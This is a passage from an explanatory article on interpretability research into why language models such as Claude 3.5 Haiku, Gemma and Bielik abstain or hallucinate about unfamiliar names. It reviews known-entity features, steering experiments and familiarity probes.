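Each extra unit of recognition lowers $C$ in two ways, because $K$ suppresses $C$ directly and also removes the support that $C$ gets from $U$. $C$ reaches zero when $K$ is 2.5, well below the Jordan level of 4. In a gate like this, fairly weak recognition is enough to switch off abstention. Lindsey and colleagues give roughly this explanation for a paper title that Haiku wrongly credited to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

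### The six interventions

Lindsey and colleagues pushed each of the three groups up or down in the original model and recorded the probabilities for the start of the answer. Some of the results were as follows, with strengths given as multiples of normal activity:

| Prompt | Change | Start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I" (opening the apology) 99.7%, "Chess" 0.01% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" features, −10× | "Chess" 39%, "Tennis" 11.5%, "Hockey" 7% |
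| Batkin | Known-answer features, +5× | "Chess" 51%, "Tennis" 14%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | Unknown-name features, −20× | "Chess" 88%, "I" 1% |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" features, +20× | "I" 54%, "Basketball" 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | Known-answer features, −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" and "Underspecified" 91% |
| Jordan | Unknown-name features, +20× | "Basketball" 99% |

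The Batkin results support the proposed circuit well. Three different changes were each predicted to weaken abstention, and all did. The result that matters is the output's switch from an apology to the name of a sport, because the changes nearly guaranteed the accompanying fall in the "can't answer" features.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the interventions made Haiku hallucinate "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess, although Lindsey and colleagues describe the sport as seemingly random. In the unaltered model, "Chess" was already the most likely sport, though far less likely than the apology. The interventions seem to have removed the apology, leaving "Chess" as the most likely answer. This fits the idea that a pathway for naming a sport was already active before the interventions.

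The Jordan results are less clear. Increasing the "can't answer" features produced an apology in slightly more than half of cases. Suppressing the known-answer features should have had a similar effect, because those features inhibit abstention, but the model produced odd single words instead. "Underspecified" may be an apology compressed into the one word the user demanded, but "Playoffs" is just a bad answer. At −20×, it is hard to tell whether the model is expressing uncertainty or has been damaged by the intervention.

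In the experiment in the last row, Lindsey and colleagues could not make Haiku abstain on Jordan by activating the unknown-name features at any strength that left the model working. Even at +20×, the "can't answer" features stayed at 8% of their Batkin level, although the graph has an excitatory edge to them from the unknown-name features.

The invented gate can explain only part of this. If someone raised $U$ to its Batkin level of 2 on the Jordan prompt, $C$ would be 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, and the model would still answer. But $C$ would be 1 at $U = 3$, and 38 at twenty times the Batkin level. The gate therefore predicts that a large enough increase in $U$ would stop the model from answering, but in Haiku even a large increase didn't. Perhaps the edge depends on an attention pattern that exists only for Batkin, or perhaps the group does less than its label implies.

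Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the failure and note that all the interesting effects required intervention strengths far above the features' activity on the original prompts. They conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism, which seems right. There is fairly good evidence that a gate exists for these prompts, but not for exactly how its features are connected.

### Earlier evidence from Gemma 2

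Four months before the Haiku study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, described similar features in Google's open Gemma 2 models, using public sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from the database Wikidata, and had the base model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

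To find features that track this difference, they recorded how often each one fired on the last token of a name. The score of feature $j$ in layer $l$ is

$$s^{\text{known}}_{l,j} = f^{\text{known}}_{l,j} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j}$$

where each $f$ is the share of known or unknown entities on which the feature fires. Swapping the two terms gives a score for unknown entities. A feature that responds only to famous cities would do well on cities and badly elsewhere, so the researchers ranked features by their worst score across the four types. They also excluded any feature that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers.

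The top unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, the smaller of the two models, fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The top known-entity feature fires on the real versions. The activity of both features had almost no correlation with the probability of the token (at most 0.07 in any model), so they don't seem to respond merely to how predictable the words are. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-entity feature fired on more of the titles (53%) than the known-entity feature did (6%), but it missed nearly half of them.

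Next, they steered the chat version of the model, which means adding a feature's direction $d$ to the residual stream:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

They did this at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn, with $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, or about twice the length of the residual stream vector. On 100 questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity direction raised abstention in Gemma 2 2B to almost 100% for all four entity types. The known-entity direction lowered abstention slightly and made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictional player it otherwise declined to answer questions about. Steering with ten random features provided a baseline.

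Steering made the model abstain only at certain strengths. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. It abstained at a steering strength $\alpha$ of 200, 300 and 400, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 700 and above the text began to break down.

In another experiment, the researchers edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction. Abstention fell sharply, which shows that the model needs something in that direction to abstain. This experiment was gentler, and arguably more convincing, because it didn't force any feature to an extreme value.

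The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, steering with the known-entity direction did not reduce abstention.

### A second route through attention

Ferrando and colleagues also found two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B that attended much more to familiar names than to unfamiliar ones. When a model recalls a fact, heads like these move attributes from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer will appear. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the two heads promoted words like "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". The Haiku graphs could not have shown this difference in attention, because they hold attention patterns fixed.

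Steering with the unknown-entity direction reduced the heads' attention to the name, even for known entities, and steering with the known-entity direction increased it. Ferrando and colleagues compared the average change across later heads with the effect of ten random features. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity direction had a larger effect than all ten, and the unknown-entity direction had a larger effect than nine. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-entity direction had a larger effect than only one random feature, although the second-ranked direction had a larger effect than nine.

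So failing to recognise a name may both promote an apology and make it harder to retrieve any facts stored in the model. If the same holds for Haiku, raising its known-answer features might also have changed the model's retrieval of facts about Batkin. The published interventions can't separate the two effects.

### What chat tuning may have added

The sparse autoencoders were trained only on the base model's activations on pretraining text, yet the directions they yielded controlled abstention in the chat model. Google's developers had used fine-tuning to teach the chat model to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism.

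This reading is sensible, and it explains why a base model would have such features. Knowing whether a name is familiar helps a model predict text, since writers describe famous and obscure people differently. Fine-tuning would then only need to connect an existing signal to a new response. But the evidence is indirect, because it shows that the direction predates chat tuning and that the chat model responds to it, but not how fine-tuning connected it to the new response.

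The same signal had less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, Gemma 2 2B favored "Yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed that only modestly.

They also looked for features that separate a chat model's right answers from its wrong ones on the questions it attempts. The best one in Gemma 2B, an older model, had an AUROC of 0.73. It fires on phrases such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it seems to represent undisclosed information in general.

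### Does the model use these features at normal strength?

Steering a feature at twice the norm of the residual stream shows what the feature can do, but the model may never use it that way without steering. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether Gemma 2 2B uses the two features that Ferrando and colleagues published for it.

Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions, reproducing the original result. Setting the same feature, at the last token of the name only, to a high value within its natural range (about the 95th percentile) raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to the extreme value that the published steering reaches raised abstention by 12 points. Much of the original effect therefore depended on pushing the feature beyond its normal range, and probably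 also on steering at more tokens.

The test could detect real effects, since refusals rose by 29 points when Che and Li set an instruction-refusal direction to a natural value.

In a second experiment, they paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped the feature's value between them. Let $Y(c, z)$ be the abstention rate on question $c$ with the feature set to $z$. If $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the known and unknown questions, $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ are the feature's normal values on them, and $\Delta$ is the normal difference in abstention, the share of the difference that the feature can reproduce is

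$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]}{\Delta}$$

The corresponding removal figure measures how much of the difference disappears when the unknown question gets the known entity's value. Che and Li did the same for a broader direction in each of two models. They calculated each direction as the difference between the model's average activity on known entities and on unknown ones.

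| What they swapped | Installed | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four effects for the single features was clearly different from zero. The average directions had larger effects. In Llama, giving a known entity the "unknown" value made the model abstain almost as often as it would on an unknown one, but removing that value from unknown entities had little effect, most likely because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the value had more effect than adding it.

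The known-entity feature also failed to improve recall when a question used a rare name. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream at the end of the name from the common-name question into the alias question recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

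These results are evidence against the view that one or two features control abstention. They are weaker evidence against the idea that familiarity controls it, because Che and Li edited one place at a time. In their own refusal control, removing the refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by only about 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues edited the weights throughout the model, which may be why their removal worked much better.

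The same doubt applies to Haiku. All six interventions used 5 to 20 times normal activity, and none copied the known-answer features' normal values from the Jordan prompt into the Batkin prompt. Copying them would be the obvious next test, but only Anthropic can run it. Lindsey and colleagues did change groups of features instead of single ones, which should capture more of a distributed signal.

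### Gemma 4 and the models that never abstain

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a much stronger effect in the newer Gemma-4-12B, using a single direction for familiarity, an internal signal that the model has met a name before, whether or not it can recall the requested fact. He asked the model in Polish about 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The direction was the difference between the model's average activity on the well-known athletes and on the other two groups, measured at layer 30 just before the answer.

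Steering the model away from familiarity raised its abstention rate on well-known athletes from 0.24 to 1.00. Steering it towards familiarity lowered the rate on obscure and invented athletes from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones. The abstention rate changed almost monotonically with steering strength. Steering with random vectors of the same size never produced an abstention and often made the output nonsensical.

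These pushes were also smaller than the ones in Gemma 2. Brzezinka scaled each to the residual stream vector $h$, which has 3,840 entries:

$$h^{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{3840}}\,d$$

At $\alpha = 8$, enough to eliminate abstention on unfamiliar names, the added vector is about 13% as long as $h$. At $\alpha = -24$ it is about 39%, while Ferrando and colleagues added about 200%. However, Brzezinka added the vector at every position, including while the model was writing its answer, so he does not claim that the model's normal reading of a name works through this direction. He also estimated the direction from the same athletes he tested it on, although a direction estimated from some of the athletes separated the others about equally well.

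A second direction, at layer 44, distinguished questions on which the model abstained from those it answered. Steering against it cut abstention on unfamiliar names from 0.73 to 0.36, but steering towards it raised abstention by only 5 to 7 points and had no effect for well-known athletes. The two directions were nearly orthogonal. This looks something like the Haiku circuit, with a familiarity signal in the middle of the model and a separate abstention signal later.

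The default carries over less well. Gemma-4-12B abstained on 52% to 64% of answers about real people but only 3% about cities, so any default it has depends heavily on the kind of question. One possible explanation is that names of people themselves promote abstaining, as they do in Haiku. The largest models from three other families (Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3) never abstained in 1,600 answers each. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could separate real from invented entities in all of them, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, so these models evidently encode something about familiarity but don't use it to decline.

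The signal is also fairly robust to the language of the question. Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English ones, and vice versa, in six Bielik and Gemma-4 models. The probes kept at least 96% of their AUROC at telling known names from invented ones. On entities they had not seen, the Bielik probes kept at least 98%, but the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74% to 93%. The names stayed in Polish throughout, so the tests changed only the language of the words around them.

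### Looking for the circuit in smaller and newer models

In an informal experiment, an independent researcher used the open *circuit-tracer* library to try to reproduce the Batkin result in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The researcher added all 4,697 transcoder features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin to the prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Adding them at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer. At five times their normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6%. In Arabic, a similar intervention already broke down at double strength.

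This is weaker support than it may seem, because the 4,697 features presumably include many that represent basketball, and adding them could transplant the answer without involving recognition. In Haiku, by contrast, activating the known-answer features made the model say that Batkin plays chess. The control experiments were more informative. Removing the same features from the Jordan prompt did about as much damage as removing an equal number of random ones. Another 106 features were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the unknown names, and removing them had almost no effect. This method did not find a compact set of known-entity features that controls Gemma 2 2B's answers, though one may exist.

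Che and Li mention two other audits from 2026 that complicate this account. In one, the directions that best detected invented entities differed from those that controlled abstention. In the other, which was a replication on Qwen, steering a single feature did not improve calibration, and removing several features increased hallucination.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the Haiku circuit in a newer frontier model, so the only evidence is about behaviour. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about entities of varying obscurity, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions and GPT-5-Mini 49.7%. These rates are consistent with a strong tendency to abstain, but many internal mechanisms could produce them.

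The benchmark shows how much a model's tendency to abstain can matter when knowledge is equal. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, mostly because Llama abstained more often.

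## A fabricated paper title traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku named chess as Michael Batkin's sport only after researchers altered its internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a hallucination that Haiku produced on its own. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Haiku replied that one of his notable papers is "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks".

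Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published that paper in 2012. It is one of the most famous papers in deep learning, but Karpathy did not write it. Haiku misattributed a real paper to a real person rather than inventing a work, although Naboulsi's counting rule would still class a real title with the wrong author as fabricated.

For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, who leads Anthropic's circuits work and is one of the study's authors. Haiku apologised and replied that it could not "confidently name a specific paper written by Josh Batson". Batson has written papers, so a correct answer existed, but abstaining was a mistake only if Haiku could have recalled one of them.

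### Activity on the two prompts

On the Batson prompt, the circuit looked much like the one for Batkin, and none of the known-answer features from the Michael Jordan prompt were active. On the Karpathy prompt, several of those known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the unknown-name and "can't answer" features.

The researchers then activated the known-answer features on the Batson prompt, which suppressed the two opposing groups and made Haiku hallucinate. The effect grew as they raised the activation. In a Stanford lecture on the work of Lindsey and colleagues, Batson recalled that Haiku then credited him with inventing the "Batson principle", which does not exist. On the Karpathy prompt, the researchers inhibited the known-answer features, which substantially strengthened the unknown-name and "can't answer" features and eventually made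 Haiku abstain.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, and that this weakened its default of declining even though it did not know the answer. They introduce the idea with "perhaps" and later describe their support for it as "some evidence". Anthropic went further in its summary for general readers, writing that the paper shows such misfires can occur when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That description doesn't fit Karpathy, because the researchers explain Haiku's choice of title by its knowledge that he works on deep learning.

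### From active features to a cause

The conclusion that mistaken recognition caused this hallucination depends on five claims:

1. Known-answer features were active on the Karpathy prompt.
2. They were active because Haiku recognised his name.
3. They suppressed the "can't answer" features.
4. Without that suppression, Haiku would have abstained.
5. Haiku did not know a paper by Karpathy.

Of these claims, the one about the features' activity is the best supported, because the researchers measured it. They had identified the features on a question about basketball, so finding them again on a question about research papers also supports the label. However, the group mixes features for known entities with features for known answers. If the active features represent familiar people, they were right to fire on Karpathy. They misfired only if they represent answerable questions and Haiku had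 no answer.

It is less certain that name recognition activated the known-answer features. The main evidence is the contrast with Batson, but the two prompts differ in more than the name's familiarity. Haiku also associates Karpathy with a field that has many famous papers, and that association might have activated the features instead. Lindsey and colleagues note that the features seem to respond to more than familiar names, and they leave open how the model determines whether it can answer correctly.

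A third prompt, about a researcher whose papers Haiku names correctly, would help. If the known-answer features were just as weak on that prompt, their activity could explain why Haiku answers such questions at all, but not why it got this one wrong.

The evidence for suppression is the graph's inhibitory edges and the intervention on the known-answer group. The intervention was almost certain to raise the "can't answer" features, so the change in Haiku's output is better evidence. That change is also evidence about whether Haiku would have abstained without the suppression.

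### Necessary, sufficient or neither

If removing the known-answer activity restores abstention, the activity was necessary for the answer on that prompt. If adding it to the Batson prompt produces an answer, it was sufficient there. Neither result implies the other, because a second signal might also suppress abstention and could combine with the first in several ways.

If either signal is enough by itself (a logical OR), adding known-answer activity for Batson produces an answer, but removing it for Karpathy changes nothing as long as the second signal remains. If the model needs both signals (a logical AND), removing one restores abstention, but adding one alone does nothing. If their effects simply add up, each change has a partial effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes distinguishing these three arrangements by combining noising, which disrupts a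 component during a normal run, with denoising, which restores one during a disrupted run.

Lindsey and colleagues ran an experiment of roughly each kind, and both changed the output. Taken at face value, the results count against a second signal that was enough on its own for Karpathy, and against a second signal that the model needs but lacked for Batson. But the researchers often pushed features to negative values, which turns a feature that inhibits abstention into one that promotes it. A strong enough push could therefore bring back the apology even if the features had contributed almost nothing to the original answer.

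The invented gate used earlier for Batkin and Jordan can illustrate this. When known-answer activity $K$ is below 3, the "can't answer" activity in that gate simplifies to $5 - 2K$. Add a second suppressing signal $R$, and suppose that the model abstains when the result is above 2:

$$C = \max(0,\; 5 - 2K - R)$$

| Invented numbers | Known-answer features do the work ($K = 2$, $R = 0$) | Another signal does most of it ($K = 0.5$, $R = 4$) |
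|---|---|---|
| Unaltered prompt | $C = 1$, answers | $C = 0$, answers |
| Known-answer features set to zero | $C = 5$, abstains | $C = 1$, answers |
| Known-answer features at −2× | $C = 13$, abstains | $C = 3$, abstains |

Setting the features to zero can show which signal mattered, whereas strong inhibition can't, because it restores abstention in both columns. Zero is also a natural value for these features, since none of them was active on the Batson prompt.

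The reverse test would set the features on the Batson prompt to the same weak activity they had on the Karpathy prompt. If Haiku then named a paper, that level of activity would be sufficient without being raised any further. Haiku hallucinated more as the activation rose, but this does not establish whether the Karpathy level would have been enough.

Weak natural activity is compatible with the explanation, since fairly weak recognition can switch off abstention in such a gate. Discussing a medical example in the lecture, Batson said that researchers often have to overcorrect when they intervene to get the full effect, probably because the model has redundant mechanisms. That would explain how the known-answer features could matter even though modest changes to them do little. But redundancy also means that something else was helping to produce the answer. It might be another copy of the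 recognition signal, which would fit the proposed account, or something unrelated to recognition.

Alternatively, Karpathy's name may have directly promoted an opening such as "One notable paper". The answer could then have become more likely than the apology even if the "can't answer" features had stayed fairly active. Lindsey and colleagues report parallel pathways in Haiku on almost every prompt they studied. For the Jordan question, they found that a pathway specific to Jordan and a general pathway for naming a sport both promoted "Basketball".

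Attention is another candidate. Batson said in the lecture that he wouldn't be surprised if attention were often crucial in choosing between strategies, with the MLP layers mostly carrying them out. Haiku's choice between answering and apologising could well work this way, and the graphs would then miss how it was made, because they freeze attention. However, Ferrando and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B with the known-entity feature increased attention to the name without reducing abstention.

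The known-answer features probably contributed to Haiku answering rather than abstaining. They were active, they pushed toward answering, and changing them could reverse the output on both prompts. It remains unproven that Haiku would have abstained if they had simply been inactive.

### Did Haiku know a paper by Karpathy?

Lindsey and colleagues treat the wrong title as a sign that Haiku did not confidently know the answer. This is a natural inference, but a model can also store a fact and fail to retrieve it.

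According to Batson, when someone asked Haiku whether it was sure, it replied that it did not really think Karpathy had written the paper. He attributes the change to the order of the steps. For the original question, Haiku had to recall a paper within the fixed number of layers available for each token, while also choosing whether to answer or apologise. Recognising a name may take fewer steps than recalling a paper, so the model could commit to answering before it had recalled one. By the follow-up question, both the name and the title were in the text, so Haiku could compare them from the early layers onward.

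If that is right, Haiku had some information about who wrote the ImageNet paper but did not use it in its first answer. The exchange is weak evidence, because a model may also withdraw a correct answer when a user questions it. A useful control would be to ask "Are you sure?" after Haiku correctly names the paper's authors.

### Why Haiku chose that title

Whether Haiku answered and what it answered were determined at different tokens. The first token distinguishes its apologies, which begin with "I", from its reply about Karpathy, which begins with "One". The title comes several tokens later, when the sentence already needs a title regardless of the activity of the "can't answer" features. Explaining the title would take a separate graph, traced back from the title's tokens.

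Lindsey and colleagues explain the model's choice of the ImageNet paper as a reasonable guess, though they did not trace it. Karpathy is known for deep learning, the ImageNet paper is famous in that field, and a model that has committed to answering can be expected to make its answer as plausible as possible. In his lecture, Batson added that pretraining rewards guesses that use whatever information the model has. With a little information, the model should produce a name in the right language, and with more, it might produce a common name from the right period.

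Another explanation is that Haiku partly recalled papers that Karpathy did write. He was the lead author of "Large-scale Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks" (2014), which shares "Classification with" and "Convolutional Neural Networks" with Haiku's answer, and a co-author of "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge" (2015), which shares "ImageNet". The model may have started to retrieve one of these titles and ended up with a more famous one made of similar words. If so, Haiku had stored something close to the answer, and the error would lie mainly in recall, with the known-answer features less wrong than the proposed account implies.

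The published evidence does not favour either explanation, but both are testable. Researchers could ask Haiku who wrote the 2014 paper, to see whether it stores the connection. They could also replace its features for deep learning with those for another field, much as they swapped Texas for California. If Haiku was guessing from Karpathy's field, it should name a famous paper from the new one.

The forced hallucinations also support treating whether Haiku answers and what it answers as separate questions. Activating the known-answer features led Haiku to name chess for Batkin and to invent a principle for Batson. For Karpathy, the same group of features was active without intervention, though more weakly, and Haiku named a real paper. These features may help determine whether Haiku answers, but the content must depend largely on the question and on what else the model associates with the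 name.

### A guess about its own knowledge

Lindsey and colleagues write that mechanisms like the known-answer features could underlie "a simple form of meta-cognition", meaning that the model represents something about what it knows. But they find it unclear whether the model does more than tell familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. It may just be making a plausible guess about what it is likely to know, based on who or what the question mentions.

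People can make the same kind of guess about someone else. Someone who hears that a friend works in AI might guess, without access to her memory, that she can name a paper by Karpathy. The guess would often be right, but it would be wrong if she knew of him without remembering any of his papers.

The Karpathy case looks more like this kind of guess than like a successful check of memory. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the circuits that assess whether Haiku can answer a question may be different from those that compute the answer, and they ask whether the model has other mechanisms for catching the resulting errors. They also conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits for this assessment. If Haiku had begun to recall one of Karpathy's real papers, its known-answer features might have been responding to stored information, and we would learn much less from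 this example about how the model assesses whether it can answer.

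## Recognising a name versus knowing the answer

The proposed explanation of the Karpathy error assumes that Haiku recognised his name but could not recall a paper by him. Testing that idea on other models means measuring three things separately:

- Familiarity, the signal that the model has met a name before, shows in its activity before it has written any of its answer.
- Recall is producing the requested fact. Researchers test it by asking the question.
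- An answerability judgement is the model's own estimate of whether it can answer correctly.

To measure the judgement, Fu and colleagues asked a model whether it could answer a question correctly and compared the probabilities of the two replies:

$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Recall needs a further distinction, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turned this into a test. They sampled eight answers to each question $q$ and calculated $g(q)$, the share of gradable answers that were correct. For a fact $f$,

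$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

$E_f$ contains two tasks that show the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact. $Q_f$ contains four ordinary questions without that text, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might name the club where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

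On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% but could not recall 25% to 33% unless they reasoned before answering. The definitions explain some of that gap, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks but as known only if it passes all four. Comparing popular and rare facts avoids this problem. Frontier models were only a few percentage points less likely to encode rare facts than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to recall them. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model never stored the fact, so it remains unclear whether Haiku had stored the title of a paper by Karpathy.

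### Three hard cases

Familiarity and recall usually go together, because people write more about famous subjects. The cases where they separate show what would happen if a model used familiarity alone to decide whether to answer:

| Question about | Decision from familiarity alone |
|---|---|
| A famous person's obscure attribute | Answer, probably wrongly |
| An obscure person's guessable attribute | Abstain, although a guess would probably be right |
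| An invented person with a realistic name | Abstain, unless the name happens to seem familiar |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) has data on something close to the first case. It tested whether models could recall entities' names and founding years. For obscure entities, the rates were similar, at 30% for names and 26% for years. Name recall rose much more with prominence than year recall did, so the gap was wider for famous entities. This fits the idea that a fact must appear often enough in training for a model to learn it, however often the name appears. Models also gave wrong answers in 37% to 47% of cases for founding years, compared with under 1% for capital cities. Almost any four-digit number is a plausible year, so a model that doesn't abstain can always produce one.

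A model can answer correctly without knowing the fact. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows about the author or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) collected thousands of confident completions about invented people, whom the models could not have known. They also checked 1,209 correct answers from GPT-2 XL that earlier interpretability work had treated as recalled facts. They judged that 510 probably relied on cues such as the sound of a name, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

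Recalled facts also differed from guesses inside the model. They depended on MLP layers in the middle of the model, while guesses and cue-based answers depended more on late MLP layers at the last token. These were old base models, but newer studies that infer knowledge from right answers can also count guesses as knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues, for instance, classed an entity as known if Gemma 2 got two of its attributes right, which it could sometimes have done by guessing.

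*Contrastive Projection* (2026) gives a rough view of the information a model has about invented names. The method subtracts the model's internal activity on one prompt from its activity on a matched prompt and reads off the tokens that the difference promotes. For Tesla it found "alternating current" and for Curie "radioactivity", but for fictional people it found only fragments of their names and unrelated tokens. Yet the spread of the model's output probabilities could not by itself separate confident recall from confident hallucination. The model can apparently have nothing stored about a person and still assign a high probability to its next word.

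### Familiarity and accuracy in the Bielik models

In July 2026, before his Gemma-4 steering experiments, Brzezinka measured familiarity and accuracy on the same names in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026). He tested four Polish Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 fabricated names in each domain. He asked, in Polish, "Who is" or "What is" followed by the name and "Answer in one sentence."

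Besides training probes, Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity in each MLP layer was at the last token of the prompt. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, one of his two measures is

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 when a single neuron has all the activity and 1/100 when a hundred neurons share it equally. The other measure was the entropy of the same shares. The hypothesis was that retrieving knowledge would concentrate activity, while an unknown name would spread it out.

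The better of the two measures separated known from fabricated names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every domain and at every size. Picking the best layer and measure inflates AUROCs, but when Brzezinka shuffled the athletes' labels and repeated the selection, 95% of the AUROCs were below about 0.72. The signal was not mainly a response to odd-looking invented strings, since it separated well-known from obscure real names just as well. It was much worse at separating obscure athletes from fabricated ones, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, so it is a poor guide to whether an unfamiliar person exists.

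For the athletes, he also collected five answers per name and had a language model grade those about the well-known ones:

| Bielik model | Familiarity, known against fabricated athletes (AUROC) | All five answers fully correct | All five correct on key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

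The familiarity signal is already close to its maximum in the smallest model, while accuracy rises steeply with size. Famous names are easy to tell from fabricated ones, so the flat AUROC does not rule out that familiarity also improves with size. The "fully correct" column somewhat understates accuracy, because the grader made no allowance for answers cut off at 64 tokens and its unreadable verdicts counted as errors. The more lenient grading avoids most of these problems and shows the same rise.

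In most of their failures, the small models identified the athlete correctly but added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A "Who is" question leaves open which facts to include, so these errors don't show that a model would fail on a specific question about Lewandowski. They do show that a model can recognise someone, and even state his profession correctly, and still invent other details about him.

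Brzezinka then tested whether the signal could predict which well-known athletes a model would get right. A probe on the 11B model reached 0.93, but several other combinations of model and grading threshold did no better than shuffled labels. The test included only 42 athletes, so it cannot rule out a useful signal of accuracy, but any such signal would have to be much weaker than the one for familiarity.

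Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.87. That test also included the obscure and fabricated athletes, so it partly measured the easier task of telling famous people from the rest. Consistent answers can also be wrong, because a model can repeat the same invented title every time.

### Two abstentions in 2,520 answers

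The Bielik models almost never abstained, even though their activity distinguished known from unknown names so well. Their 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of which were about obscure or fabricated people, included two abstentions and one hedged reply. Both abstentions came from the 11B model, one about an obscure athlete and one about a fabricated one.

Asking for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged abstaining, so Brzezinka gave the same prompts to Gemma-4-12B. This model abstained in all five samples for 7 of the 42 well-known athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 24 of the fabricated ones. A smaller Gemma-4 model did not do so for any athlete. The prompt evidently allows models to abstain, and the difference between Bielik-11B and Gemma-4-12B most likely comes from their training.

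Gemma abstained selectively, but its remaining answers were still unreliable. In Brzezinka's later study of Polish people and places, Gemma-4-12B answered questions about 149 real entities, but most of its sampled answers were correct for only 13 of them. Polish entities are a hard test for a model without a Polish focus. Even so, a filter that removes many unfamiliar names leaves the cases where the model recognises a name but knows little about the person or place.

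### Judging whether it can answer

A model could do better if it judged whether it can answer a question by whether it can recall the fact, and not just by whether the name is familiar. The November 2026 study by Fu and colleagues takes the term "feeling of knowing" from psychology, where it means a person's sense that they could come up with an answer. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued that people infer this feeling from whatever comes to mind and cannot directly check what is in their memory. If models did something similar, a question that brought up plenty of related material could lead a model to judge confidently that it knew the answer even when it didn't.

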